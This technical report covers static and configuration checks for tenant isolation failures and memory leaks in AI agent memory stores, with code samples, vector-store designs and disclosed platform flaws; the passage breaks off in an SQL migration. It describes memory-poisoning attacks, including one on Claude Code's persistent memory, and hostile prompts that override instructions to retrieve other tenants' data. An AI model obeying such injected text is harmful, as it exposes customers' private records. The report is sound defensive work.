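# Finding tenant isolation failures and memory leaks in AI agent code before deployment

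## Agent memory, tenants and static analysis

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan steps and to call tools such as search engines, databases and e-mail. Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent keeps information about a user in ordinary storage, and ordinary code controls what is written and read. Companies that sell agents often serve many customers from one installation. A tenant is a customer, organisation or user whose data must be kept separate from that of others in the same system. Tenant isolation means that no request made for one tenant reads or changes another tenant's data without permission.

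When tenant isolation fails, an agent may answer one company's question with another company's records. Memory leakage is a broader term that covers stored memory reaching any person, agent or outside service not entitled to it, whether across tenants or within one. Developers can look for such failures in a running system by sending requests and inspecting the answers. They can also look before release using static analysis, which examines code and configuration without running the program.

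### The path of one memory

*Agentic AI* (2025), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body that publishes security guidance, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from persistent long-term memory, which requires external storage. If a user at a firm called Alder tells a support agent that Alder's contract renews in March, that sentence is part of the text sent to the model during the session. To keep it after the session ends, the agent must save it to disk.

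The agent's code first passes the sentence to an embedding model, which returns an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. The code then writes the embedding, the original sentence and usually a few extra fields (a date, a tenant identifier) to a vector store, a database that holds embeddings and returns those nearest to a query. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* describes developers combining LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, with vector databases to keep large volumes of past interactions, and names mem0 and Zep as tools that add memory to language models.

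Weeks later someone at Alder asks when to start renegotiating. The code embeds the question with the same embedding model and requests the *k* nearest entries from the store, which is called nearest-neighbour search. It then adds the text of those entries to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. This pattern is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Once a memory is in the context, the model may repeat it, paraphrase it or pass it to a tool, so the code has to check permissions earlier, when it chooses what to fetch.

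### Why similarity cannot stand in for permission

Now give Alder a neighbour, a second tenant called Birch, in the same vector store. To keep the arithmetic visible, let embeddings have two numbers instead of a thousand. Alder's question has the embedding (1, 0). The store holds one memory from each tenant: Alder's at (0.6, 0.8) and Birch's at (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

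cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

All three arrows have length 1, so the denominator drops out and only the products remain.

| Memory | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder's (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Birch's (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 |

An unfiltered search made for Alder returns Birch's memory first, even though there was no attack and the search worked as designed. The formula doesn't include who owns a memory.

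Tuning the search does not help. With *k* = 2, the store returns both memories. A minimum score fails too, because any threshold low enough to admit Alder's own memory at 0.6 also admits Birch's at 0.8. A better embedding model would not solve the problem either, because two firms in the same trade write similar sentences about contracts, and a good model places similar sentences close together. Tenants have to be separated by something other than embedding similarity, for instance a metadata filter (a condition on fields stored beside an embedding, such as the tenant identifier) or a separate partition for each tenant.

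Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that most agent-memory systems, including Letta, Mem0, Zep and LangMem, assume a single agent reading from a store with largely unconstrained access. That assumption is reasonable when one person talks to one assistant, but not when a company serves many customers with the same code. The team has an interest in the comparison because it has its own multi-tenant memory service, MemClaw, but the mechanism it describes is the one in the table above. The team's proposed design generates candidates by similarity, then filters them by policy before ranking and delivering them.

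### The property to check

In plain words, every memory returned must be one the caller may see, on every path that reads memory. The caller is the authenticated user or agent on whose behalf a request is made. Margalit and colleagues write this as a formal condition, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

*m* ∈ *R*(*c*, *q*) ⟹ auth(*c*, *s*ₘ, *G*)

Here *R*(*c*, *q*) is the set of memories that caller *c* receives for query *q*, *s*ₘ is the scope attached to memory *m*, *G* is the set of rules in force, and auth is true when those rules let *c* view a memory with that scope. In the example, Birch's memory is in the result and auth is false, so the condition fails. If Birch had agreed to share that memory with Alder, auth would be true and the same search would be allowed. Someone reading the code therefore also needs to know the sharing rules, which may not appear in the code.

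A memory may belong to one agent, a group of agents or the whole tenant, so checking only the tenant does not protect an agent's or group's memories from other agents in the same tenant. The requirement also applies to paths other than search. Memory services typically let a program fetch an entry by its identifier, and may also offer listing and export. In MemClaw, search respected scopes within a tenant, but fetching by identifier initially did not.

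An empty result always satisfies the formula, so even a service that returns nothing passes. The formula also covers only reads, but tenant isolation applies to changes too. A second condition must therefore require that every memory a request creates, alters or deletes is stored where the caller has the right to make that change.

### Who is asking, and what they may see

Authentication (AuthN) establishes who is making a request, and authorization (AuthZ) establishes what that person or program may see or do. Code can authenticate users correctly and still omit authorization entirely. *CWE-862* gives an example. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. In the example, a bulletin board lets users send each other private messages. The program checks the user's name and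 password and stops if either is wrong. It then displays the message whose number the user supplied, without checking that it was addressed to that user, so any member can read everyone's private messages.

CWE-862, missing authorization, occurs when software doesn't check whether someone is allowed to access a resource or perform an action. MITRE notes that the flaw may arise when developers port a single-user application to a multi-user environment, much as happens when a personal assistant's memory becomes a company-wide service. Missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). That ranking covers all kinds of software and has no separate figure for agents or vector stores.

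A related label is CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-639*, a web page lists a user's own invoices, and the program looks up the chosen one by number. The code is safe against SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. But the query selects on the invoice number alone, so a user who bypasses the list and submits another user's invoice number receives that invoice. Security writers also call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) and, with a somewhat broader meaning, broken object level authorization (BOLA). Identifiers that are hard to guess make the attack harder, but the code still doesn't check who owns the invoice.

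Both flaws carry over to agent memory with little change. Consider this function, in simplified Python:

```python
def recall(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    query = embed(request.text)
    return store.search(query, top_k=5,
                        filter={"tenant": request.tenant_id})
```

The function authenticates the user and filters by tenant, but it takes the tenant identifier from the request, so a Birch user can enter Alder's identifier. This flaw is CWE-639. Replacing `request.tenant_id` with `user.tenant_id`, which the server derives from the login, fixes it. Deleting the filter would produce CWE-862, missing authorization. The distinction between the two labels is not strict in practice, since MITRE's bulletin board example is filed under missing authorization but also takes the message number from the user.

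An agent's database query often involves two identities. The user logs in to the application, but the agent connects to the database with its own key, which may give access to every tenant's data. OWASP calls the resulting danger a confused deputy, in which an agent with higher privileges than the user is tricked into using them on the user's behalf. The database authenticates the agent correctly but grants it far more access than the user should have.

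### Crossing, leaking and planting

Three different things can go wrong with stored memory, and a tool that finds one of them may be useless for the others.

Memories can cross between tenants, as in the Alder and Birch example. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a nearly identical attack scenario, in which groups share one vector database and a query from one group's model retrieves another group's embeddings. OWASP recommends a permission-aware store with strict partitioning. The category is eighth in the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that it is ninth in the 2026 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the newer text explicitly covers AI memory and warns that attackers may infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication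 controls are in place. Although OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition, the ranking is weak evidence of how often tenants see each other's data, because the category also includes poisoned documents and other attacks on retrieval.

Memory can also leave the system without a second tenant being involved. Alder's own agent might write Alder's memories to a log that a contractor reads, or send them to an outside service as part of a tool call. A tenant filter would not stop either leak, because the memories belong to Alder. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys the risks of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The risks it lists include data theft through malicious or spoofed servers, leaks between tools and workflows, and accidental cases in which a tool with overly broad access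 brings private data into the model's context or the logs. Embeddings are sensitive data too, because attackers can invert them and recover much of the source text, according to OWASP's LLM08 entry.

In the third failure, an attacker plants a false memory and the agent later acts on it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a separate ranking for agents, lists this as ASI06, memory and context poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, recounts a case from Cisco's research on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer cloned a repository and approved the installation of a dependency. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory, its global hooks (scripts that can shape every interaction) and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats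 as highly trusted. It could then shape the agent's behaviour across sessions, projects and reboots. After Cisco disclosed the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which narrowed the high-trust route that Cisco had found.

Perfect tenant isolation would not have stopped that attack, because the planted text was in the victim's own memory, which the victim was authorized to read. Planting text becomes an isolation failure when the write crosses a boundary. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker corrupts a customer-service application's shared memory with wrong refund policies, which other agents then apply.

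### Reading code without running it

A static analysis tool starts by parsing the program into a syntax tree, in which each expression is a node and its parts are branches below it. In the function above, the call to `store.search` is a node with branches for the query, the number of results and the filter. A simple rule can check every such call and report those with no filter branch. It would catch the version without a filter but miss the version with `request.tenant_id`, because that call has a filter branch, even though its value is wrong.

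To catch that one, the tool has to follow data. It models control flow (which statements can run after which) and data flow (which values can reach which variables), then looks for paths from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where the value has an effect that matters. This is usually called taint tracking. Here the source is the request and the sink is the tenant value in the filter. The rule has to specify the tenant value, not the whole search call, because `request.text` legitimately flows from the request into the same call.

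Even a precise rule can be wrong about a particular program. Suppose a consultant works for both Alder and Birch and picks a tenant from a menu. The tenant identifier then has to come from the request, which is safe if the code confirms the consultant's membership before searching. A tool will raise a false alarm if it does not recognise the function that confirms membership, while one that accepts any function named `check_access` will miss the flaw when that function checks something else. No analysis can decide such questions correctly for every possible program, so tool designers choose which kind of error to tolerate.

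Recall is the share of real flaws that a method reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If a program has 10 real flaws and a tool makes 20 reports, 8 of them correct, recall is 80% and precision is 40%. Developers must sort through 12 false alarms, and 2 flaws remain in the released program. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone can inspect each report. Measuring recall requires knowing every flaw in the program, so researchers usually estimate it on collections of code with known flaws, and the estimate may not hold for other code. Missed flaws matter a lot for tenant isolation, because one unguarded path is enough to break it.

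MITRE rates automated static analysis "Limited" for missing authorization and "High" for the user-controlled key. It gives the lower rating because tools have difficulty with custom authorization schemes and report functions that are meant to be open to everyone. Manual methods get "Moderate" for missing authorization, with a warning that people may not cover enough of the code in the time they have. For the "High" rating, MITRE cites the search for routes between sources and sinks. It gives no measured recall or precision for either automated rating, and "High" looks generous, because a corrected version of the invoice program would still pass the user's invoice number to the database. The route from source to sink would be the same, and the only difference would be an ownership check, code that establishes that the requested record belongs to, or is shared with, the caller.

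## How vector stores separate tenants, and how code breaks the separation

Developers keep tenants apart in a vector store in four main ways. They can give each tenant a separate database or collection (a named set of records that a program searches together). They can divide one collection into namespaces, which are named partitions that a query searches one at a time. They can put all tenants in one partition and attach a metadata filter to every search. Or they can search everything and then remove other tenants' memories from the results.

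In all four designs, the application specifies which tenant a request is for. If the code passes Alder's identifier while serving a Birch user, all four return Alder's memories. They differ much more when the code passes no identifier.

| Design | What confines the search | What one forgotten argument exposes | What an inspector must find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database or collection per tenant | The store, once the code has opened the right collection | Usually nothing, because the request is invalid without a name | Where the name comes from, and which credentials open the collection |
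| Namespace per tenant | The store, within the named partition | The default namespace, or nothing, depending on the product | A namespace on every read and every write, with a value that comes from the login |
| Filter during the search | The store, using a condition that the code supplies | Every tenant's memories | A tenant condition on every call |
| Filter after the search | The application alone | Every tenant's memories | A filtering step on every path from the search to the model |

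### A database or collection per tenant

Chroma, an open-source vector store, has three levels: a tenant contains databases, and a database contains collections. Chroma Cookbook's *Naive Multi-tenancy Strategies* shows how to separate users at any of these levels. With a collection per user, the code builds a name from the user's identifier and searches the collection with that name:

```python
memories = client.get_collection(f"memories-{user.id}")
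results = memories.query(query_texts=[question])
```

This code has no filter and doesn't need one, because the collection holds only one user's records. Only the collection's name separates one user's records from another's, and the guide warns that a mistake in the name can leak data between users. It adds that the application must decide who may see what and enforce that decision. Single-node Chroma keeps all tenants, databases and collections in one SQLite database, according to another page of the Chroma Cookbook, so a program that can open that database directly can read everyone's records.

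Chroma's *Query collection*, the reference page for the search request, lists the tenant, database and collection as required and the metadata filter as optional. Code that omits the collection can't send a valid request, while code that omits the filter gets results as usual. Since forgetting the collection does little harm, an inspector has to check where the collection name comes from. A name built from the login is safe, but one taken from the request is safe only if the code checks who owns the collection. If the tenant is a constant such as `DEFAULT_TENANT`, any separation has to happen at a lower level.

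Giving each tenant a separate collection adds overhead. Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy*, the guide for another open-source store, says that this is rarely the most efficient approach and recommends it only for a limited number of tenants that need strict isolation. Documents shared by several tenants also need their own collection, which the code must search separately.

### A namespace per tenant

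Pinecone, a hosted vector store, recommends one namespace per customer. Its serverless version stores each namespace separately, which isolates tenants more strongly than a shared namespace and also makes searches cheaper. According to Pinecone's *Implement multitenancy*, a search costs one read unit per gigabyte in the namespace. With 100 tenants of 1 GB each, searching one tenant's namespace costs 1 read unit. Searching a shared 100 GB namespace with a metadata filter costs 100, because Pinecone scans all the data regardless of the filter. The namespace limit ranges from 100 on the Starter plan to 1,000,000 on the Enterprise plan.

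If the code omits the namespace, the operation uses the empty string, which stands for the default namespace, according to Pinecone's *Working with namespaces*. If the code writes Alder's memory to the namespace `alder` and later searches without naming one, the search looks in the default namespace and returns nothing, with no error or log entry. Pinecone calls this the most common way to "lose" data, but the mistake doesn't expose the memory to anyone else.

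The dangerous case is when the writes omit the namespace too. Alder's and Birch's memories then land together in the default namespace, and every search that omits the name covers both. A developer who forgets the argument on only one side sees empty results and investigates, but forgetting it on both sides leaves a product that seems to work. An inspector therefore has to check writes and reads as a pair. The inspector also has to look for `query_namespaces`, which searches a list of namespaces and merges the results, and check who supplied the list. The argument may be some distance from the search call, since memory layers wrap the store. For example, Mem0's *Pinecone* describes a `namespace` parameter that Mem0 offers for separating users.

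Weaviate, a fourth store, has multi-tenancy off by default, and a developer turns it on in the collection's definition. Every read, write and search must then name a tenant, according to Weaviate's *Multi-tenancy operations*. If a request doesn't, Weaviate returns an error, whereas Pinecone searches the default namespace. *BUG*, a post on Weaviate's forum, describes a developer who supplied a tenant when deleting a reference between two objects but still got an error that the class "has multi-tenancy enabled, but request was without tenant". Weaviate wrongly rejected the request, which is safer than running it without a tenant.

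This makes inspection much simpler, because one line of configuration rules out a forgotten tenant argument and leaves only wrong values to find. The setting also covers fetching by identifier, because Weaviate combines the tenant's identifier with the object's, according to Weaviate's *Data structure*. Each tenant gets its own shard (a separately stored part of the data) and its own index. Weaviate says that one server can easily hold 50,000 or more active tenants, although the test cluster it describes held 18,000 to 19,000 per server. If the optional automatic tenant creation is on, a write to a misspelt name creates a new tenant. One customer's memories can then be split between `TenantOne` and `tenantOne`, and searches of the real tenant miss the memories stored under the misspelt name.

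### A metadata filter during the search

For large numbers of small tenants, Qdrant recommends a single collection in which every record carries a field such as `group_id` and every query filters on that field. Qdrant applies the filter only if the code sends it, and it accepts queries without one. Its guide discusses these "global requests" in terms of speed, because they have to scan all groups to find the nearest neighbours, but they also break tenant isolation.

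Qdrant's `is_tenant` setting could mislead an inspector because it looks like Weaviate's switch. Setting it to true on the tenant field only makes Qdrant keep each tenant's records close together on disk, so that it can read them faster. A search without a tenant filter still covers every tenant's records.

Qdrant also lets developers give large tenants their own shards and leave small ones in a shared fallback shard. A request names both shards, and Qdrant sends it to the fallback if the tenant has no shard of its own. The query still needs the tenant filter, because the fallback shard holds many tenants. Code that names a shard but omits the filter may look safe in a test with a large customer and then return other tenants' data to a small one.

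Keyword search can leak a little information between tenants even when the filter is correct. Qdrant gives rare words more weight, and by default it measures rarity across all tenants in the shard. Birch's documents can therefore change the order of Alder's results, though not their content. Qdrant 1.19.0 added a parameter that restricts the measurement to one tenant. An inspector who checks only for a tenant filter would miss this leak.

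### A filter after the search

Return to the store with two memories, where Birch's has a similarity of 0.8 to Alder's question and Alder's own has 0.6. The code asks for the single nearest entry and then removes anything that isn't Alder's:

```python
hits = store.search(query, top_k=1)
return [m for m in hits if m.tenant == user.tenant_id]
```

The search returns Birch's memory and the second line drops it. This keeps the memory from Alder, but Alder gets an empty list even though the store holds a relevant memory of Alder's. If the code instead passes `filter={"tenant": user.tenant_id}` to the search, the store ranks only Alder's entries and returns the one at 0.6.

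Developers usually respond by fetching more candidates than they need. Let *K* be the number of candidates and *p* Alder's share of the store. If similarity were unrelated to ownership, about *K* × *p* candidates would survive the filter on average. With 1,000 tenants of equal size and 25 candidates, that is 0.025, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. For five to survive on average, the code would need to fetch 5,000. Real searches do better because Alder's questions tend to resemble Alder's memories, but the advantage shrinks when other tenants are in the same business.

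Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a vector-search extension for SQLite. Their code fetched five times as many text chunks as it needed and then filtered them. They report retrieval recall, which is the share of relevant entries that a search returns, not the share of flaws that a tool finds. It fell from 1.000 in a store of 100 chunks to 0.100 at 1,000, 0.010 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. Each figure is exactly 100 divided by the size of the store. Real documents would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the speed of the decline probably reflects how the researchers built the test, but its direction agrees with the arithmetic above.

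They recommend stores that can filter during the search, and name pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. However, with pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, PostgreSQL may pick candidates from an approximate index first and apply the tenant condition afterwards, even when the condition is inside the query. So the source code alone doesn't always show when the filter takes effect.

Filtering afterwards also creates a security risk. By the time the second line runs, Birch's text is already in the application's memory. A log statement, a cache, or a call to an outside re-ranking service between the two lines would leak it. An inspector has to confirm that every path includes the filter and that nothing uses the raw results before the filter runs.

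### Four versions of one memory service

The following versions of one small service differ in how they choose the tenant. All tenants share a single collection, as in Qdrant's recommended design, and `authenticate` returns the logged-in user with the tenant that the server has on record for that user. Version 1 searches with no tenant filter:

```python
# Version 1
def recall(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
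    query = embed(request.text)
    return store.search(query, top_k=5)
```

The code identifies the caller but never uses that identity, so it runs the unfiltered search that returned Birch's memory to Alder. Testing the service with a single tenant would not reveal the problem.

Version 2 has a filter, but the value comes from outside. It may be a field in the body of the request, as in the earlier example of CWE-639. Only the last statement differs from Version 1:

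```python
# Version 2, tenant from the request body
    return store.search(query, top_k=5,
                        filter={"tenant": request.tenant_id})
```

In an agent, the language model may fill it in instead. Here `@tool` marks a function that the model can call with arguments of its choosing:

```python
# Version 2, tenant from the model
@tool
def recall_memory(text, tenant_id):
    return store.search(embed(text), top_k=5,
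                        filter={"tenant": tenant_id})
```

Both forms give correct answers as long as nobody tries to get another tenant's data. In the first, a Birch user can read Alder's memories just by editing the request. In the second, the user can ask the model to look up Alder's memories, or a document that the agent reads can contain an instruction to do so. Instructing the model in the system prompt to use only the current tenant's identifier would make this less likely but not impossible.

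Version 3 takes the tenant from the authenticated session:

```python
# Version 3
def recall(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    query = embed(request.text)
    return store.search(query, top_k=5,
                        filter={"tenant": user.tenant_id})
```

A developer can do the same in a tool by removing `tenant_id` from the arguments that the model can set and having the surrounding code supply it from the session. Version 3 keeps tenants apart on this path if the server's record of the user's tenant is right and the code that writes memories labels them correctly. If that code took the label from the request, a Birch user could store a memory labeled as Alder's, and Version 3 would return it to Alder. The filter also doesn't separate two users within the same tenant.

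Version 4 has the same `recall` function as Version 3 and adds a second way to read:

```python
# Version 4 = Version 3 plus this function
def get_memory(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    return store.fetch(request.memory_id)
```

A user interface needs something like this when a person clicks on a memory to read or edit it. A Birch user who learns the identifier of one of Alder's memories can fetch it. The repair is an ownership check between the fetch and the return:

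```python
    memory = store.fetch(request.memory_id)
    if memory is None or memory.tenant != user.tenant_id:
        raise NotFound()
    return memory
```

The result depends on the store as well as the code. On a Weaviate collection with multi-tenancy enabled, Version 1's search and Version 4's fetch would both raise an error because they don't specify a tenant. Version 2 would run because it specifies one.

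### What experiments have measured

Arceo and Narsing compared an unfiltered search with one filtered by the tenant taken from the user's login. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 synthetic documents each and some overlap in topics, and ran 300 probes in which a user of one tenant searched for another tenant's documents. The unfiltered search returned at least one forbidden chunk in 98 to 100% of the probes, while the filtered search never returned any.

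The high figure comes from deliberate attempts. A finance user who asks for engineering documents will nearly always get them if the store has them and doesn't filter, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions cause leaks. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, the researchers set the similarity between tenants' texts to about 0.95, and 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. That rate depends on the similarity they chose, so a company whose customers store very different things would see less leakage, and one that serves fifty law firms might see more.

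The paper lists the assumptions behind the zero: the login maps each user to the right tenant, documents carry the right owner from the start, and the store applies filters correctly. The test used a simple mock login that satisfied the first assumption. So the experiment supports the claim that code like Version 3 works, which the filter's logic already suggests, but an inspector still has to find out whether a given program is like Version 3. Arceo and Narsing also have a stake in the result, because OGX, the open-source agent server they tested, implements their own design.

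The more informative tests used 90 hostile prompts, which tried tactics such as overriding the instructions or impersonating a privileged role. Without access control, 72 of them retrieved another tenant's data when the client ran the agent's loop, and 56 did when the server ran it. With access control, none succeeded in either arrangement, because the tenant's identity came from the login token, which no prompt can change. This result would not apply to the tool form of Version 2, where the model picks the tenant.

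The protection added about 19 milliseconds to a search, 14 of them for checking the login with the authentication server, while the model's answer took seconds. The researchers found no leakage when the client called the protected search itself, but they point out that a compromised client could call an unprotected one, so a correct filter in client code is not enough to keep tenants separate.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compares two architectures. In the conventional one, application code combines vector database results with records from a separate metadata store. In the other, PostgreSQL does everything in one query. Over 1,000 queries, the paper reports 0.2% leakage for the first and 0% for the second, and it concludes that PostgreSQL makes leakage impossible.

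The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers simulated the conventional architecture with separate PostgreSQL tables, not a specialised vector database. They also simulated the application filter bugs that caused the leaks, and the paper doesn't describe those bugs or how often they occurred. The 0.2% leak rate, which is two queries, therefore reflects the simulation's settings. If both architectures leaked at the same rate, two leaks would both occur in the conventional one a quarter of the time by chance.

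The "database enforcement" in the comparison is weaker than the term suggests, because the application writes the published query's tenant condition, `WHERE tenant_id =` followed by a value. If a developer leaves it out, PostgreSQL returns every tenant's rows, exactly as in Version 1. Row-level security, in which the database adds the rule to each query, would be a real difference, but the published query doesn't show it. Budigi and Sirigiri have compared a filter with a bug in it to a filter without one. Their design may still have a smaller benefit, because putting the condition in the same statement as the search leaves less code in which to make a mistake. They estimate that it needs about 120 lines of synchronisation code, against 1,800 for the conventional design.

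### Flaws in released agent platforms

Disclosed flaws give better evidence of the mistakes developers make, though not of how common they are. Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface for language models, keeps each user's memories in a separate collection named `user-memory-` plus the user's identifier. The server's search function accepted a list of collection names and checked only that the caller had logged in. *PYSEC-2026-2765* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, describes the attack on release 0.8.3. The researcher logged in as an ordinary user, called a user-search function that returned everyone's identifiers, and then retrieved the administrator's private memories by searching their collection by name.

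This is Version 2 with a collection name in place of a tenant identifier. Giving each user a collection offered no protection, because the caller chose the collection. The attack on memories needed an experimental memory feature, but the same function also exposed uploaded files in the default configuration to anyone who knew a file's identifier. The maintainers fixed the flaw in release 0.8.6 with a function that works roughly like this:

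```python
def check_collections(names, user):
    for name in names:
        if name.startswith("user-memory-"):
            require(name == f"user-memory-{user.id}")
        elif name.startswith("file-"):
            require(may_read_file(user, name))
        # any other name passes
```

A second flaw in Open WebUI exposed its knowledge bases, which are sets of documents that users can keep private or share. Open WebUI names their collections with an identifier and no prefix. Orr (2026), in *PYSEC-2026-2699*, found that in release 0.8.11 any logged-in user who knew a private knowledge base's identifier could read its contents. The identifiers are random, but they appear in web addresses, shared chats and the descriptions of shared models.

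The flaws in write access were worse than those in read access. Five functions that add content to a collection never checked whether the caller was allowed to write to it. Two of them, for web pages and YouTube transcripts, replaced the existing collection by default, so one request could destroy a knowledge base or fill it with the attacker's text.

Orr, who works at the security company Tenable, proposed adding a branch for all remaining names that looks up the knowledge base and its sharing rules, and a check for write permission in the five functions. Release 0.9.5 fixed the flaw. The proposed branch refuses a request only if it finds a knowledge base with that name and the caller lacks access, so a future kind of collection could go unchecked, as knowledge bases did. Refusing every unrecognised name would be safer, but it would cause errors whenever a developer adds a legitimate kind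 of collection. An inspector who confirmed only that the search function calls an access check would have missed the flaw in release 0.8.11.

Users of Open WebUI 0.3.8 could also edit each other's memories by identifier, according to GCVE's *GHSA-xcvc-5hgv-phqg* (2024). GitLab's *CVE-2026-44570* (2026) reports inconsistent checks in Open WebUI that let a standard user view, delete and restore other people's memories. Both cases resemble Version 4, where a neighbouring function is flawed even though the search may be sound.

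Aegra, an open-source server for agents, had the same weakness in stored conversations, which it calls threads. Its database query filtered by owner when a user read a thread, but not when a user started a new run of the agent on an existing thread. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2328* (2026), Aegra relied on handlers written by whoever installs it to decide whether to allow a request, and allowed the request if there was no handler. An attacker with another user's thread identifier could read the whole conversation and add messages to it. The attacker's run didn't appear in the victim's list of runs because it was recorded under the attacker's identifier.

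Since release 0.9.7, the server checks the database before starting a run to confirm that the thread belongs to the authenticated user. If it belongs to someone else, the server returns "not found", which also hides whether the thread exists. Functions that create a new thread identifier on the server were never vulnerable, because the caller couldn't supply one. The flaw concerns conversation state fetched by identifier, so it is relevant to Version 4's fetch but not to similarity search.

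Two further cases involve changes to stored data. Khoj, an assistant that searches a user's own documents, can connect to the note-taking service Notion. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69207* (2026) describes how the function that completed the connection accepted any user's identifier from the request without checking that this user had started the process. An attacker could attach their own Notion configuration to a victim's account and plant documents in the victim's search index. Version 2 makes the same mistake when reading data.

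Stigmem-node, a server that stores facts for several tenants, repeated Version 1's mistake in a maintenance job that expires old facts. According to GitLab's *GHSA-6gqw-jqv7-v88m* (2026), a caller with write access to one tenant could start the job, which then acted on every tenant's facts. The queries that selected the facts had no tenant condition, and the code never passed the caller's tenant to the background worker that ran them. Someone reading only the function that receives the request would see a caller with a valid credential but not the query that lacks the condition, which is in a different file and runs later.

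## Checking configuration: exposed databases, shared keys and database rules

A correct tenant filter in the application's code doesn't stop an attacker who can connect directly to the vector store, because that attacker never runs the code. An inspector can read three kinds of file before release. Deployment files specify which programs to start and with what settings. Infrastructure definitions describe the machines, networks and firewalls around those programs. Database migrations are scripts that create and alter tables in a fixed order.

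### Open ports and missing passwords

Qdrant's tutorial on securing a self-hosted server begins with a file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts programs from a written description:

```yaml
services:
  qdrant:
    image: qdrant/qdrant
    ports:
      - "6333:6333"
```

The last line makes the database reachable through every network interface of the machine. Writing `"127.0.0.1:6333:6333"` would limit access to programs on the same machine. The file also sets no API key, and Qdrant's *Security &amp; Access Control* warns that a self-hosted server without one accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Qdrant's cloud service requires a key by default.

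A rule that searches for dangerous values would pass this file because the danger comes from a missing line, so the inspector has to know each product's defaults. Whether the port is open to the whole internet also depends on the firewall, which is usually configured in the infrastructure definition and sometimes in another team's repository.

Similarly, Qdrant's *Secure Every Deployment* lists encryption of network traffic and stored data as built in on its cloud but as the customer's job on a self-hosted server. An inspector can look for a certificate in the server's settings and an encrypted disk in the infrastructure definition. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but not from someone who sends a search, because the server decrypts whatever it needs to answer.

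Like self-hosted Qdrant, Chroma does not require authentication by default, according to Chroma documentation quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet. It requested the collections and their contents from each one, and 406 (35%) returned data. The others returned an authentication error or were empty, so more than 35% may have required no login. Most of the 406 held little more than experiments, but one had 4,315 collections and another appeared to hold customer-support chat logs.

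Other counts are harder to interpret. Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication in July 2025. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) reports 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and mid-December 2025, but not how many required a login. That count accumulated over more than three months, so it doesn't show that exposure doubled after UpGuard's survey. The paper also reports 39 public hosts running Graphiti Agent Memory, a tool that gives agents persistent memory, which is the figure most relevant to this report. None of these surveys estimates how many servers held several tenants' data, or how many exposures a check of the deployment files would have caught.

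LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant server with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Orca Security found an open store behind a support-ticket system. The store contained passwords that customers had sent to support staff, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to accounts on other platforms. Both companies sell or promote scanning services, and neither gives a count of vector stores.

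### One key for every service

If a database requires a key, an inspector can also check what that key gives access to. Qdrant has an admin key with full access, a read-only key that can read every collection, and granular keys that an operator can limit to particular collections. If the agent, a reporting job and the website's front end all use the same admin key, an attacker who gets it from any of them can read and delete everything in the database. An inspector can find a shared key by searching the deployment files for the secret's name and listing the services that receive it.

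According to PointGuard AI, versions of the document-chat application AnythingLLM before 1.10.0 returned the Qdrant key in plain text from a setup page that required no login. Anyone could therefore get the key, even though the database's authentication was on. A key with fewer permissions would have limited the damage, but checking the files in the Qdrant deployment would not have revealed the leak.

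Even a granular key doesn't separate tenants who share a collection, so the application still has to filter by tenant. Two features of these keys could mislead an inspector. The first is a condition called `value_exists`, which makes Qdrant check that a matching record exists in a named collection before accepting the key for everything else it covers. It lets an operator cancel the key by changing that record, but a condition such as `tenant` equal to `alder` looks like a tenant filter. The second is the `access` field, which states what the key may do. If the code that creates the key leaves this field out, Qdrant grants full management rights, so a key with only an expiry date has those rights until it expires.

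### A tenant rule inside PostgreSQL

Row-level security lets the database add the tenant condition itself. With pgvector, PostgreSQL stores embeddings in an ordinary table, so the same mechanism covers similarity search. The following migration creates a table for the two-number embeddings of Alder and Birch:

```sql
CREATE TABLE memories (
    id bigint PRIMARY KEY,
    tenant_id text NOT NULL,
    body text,
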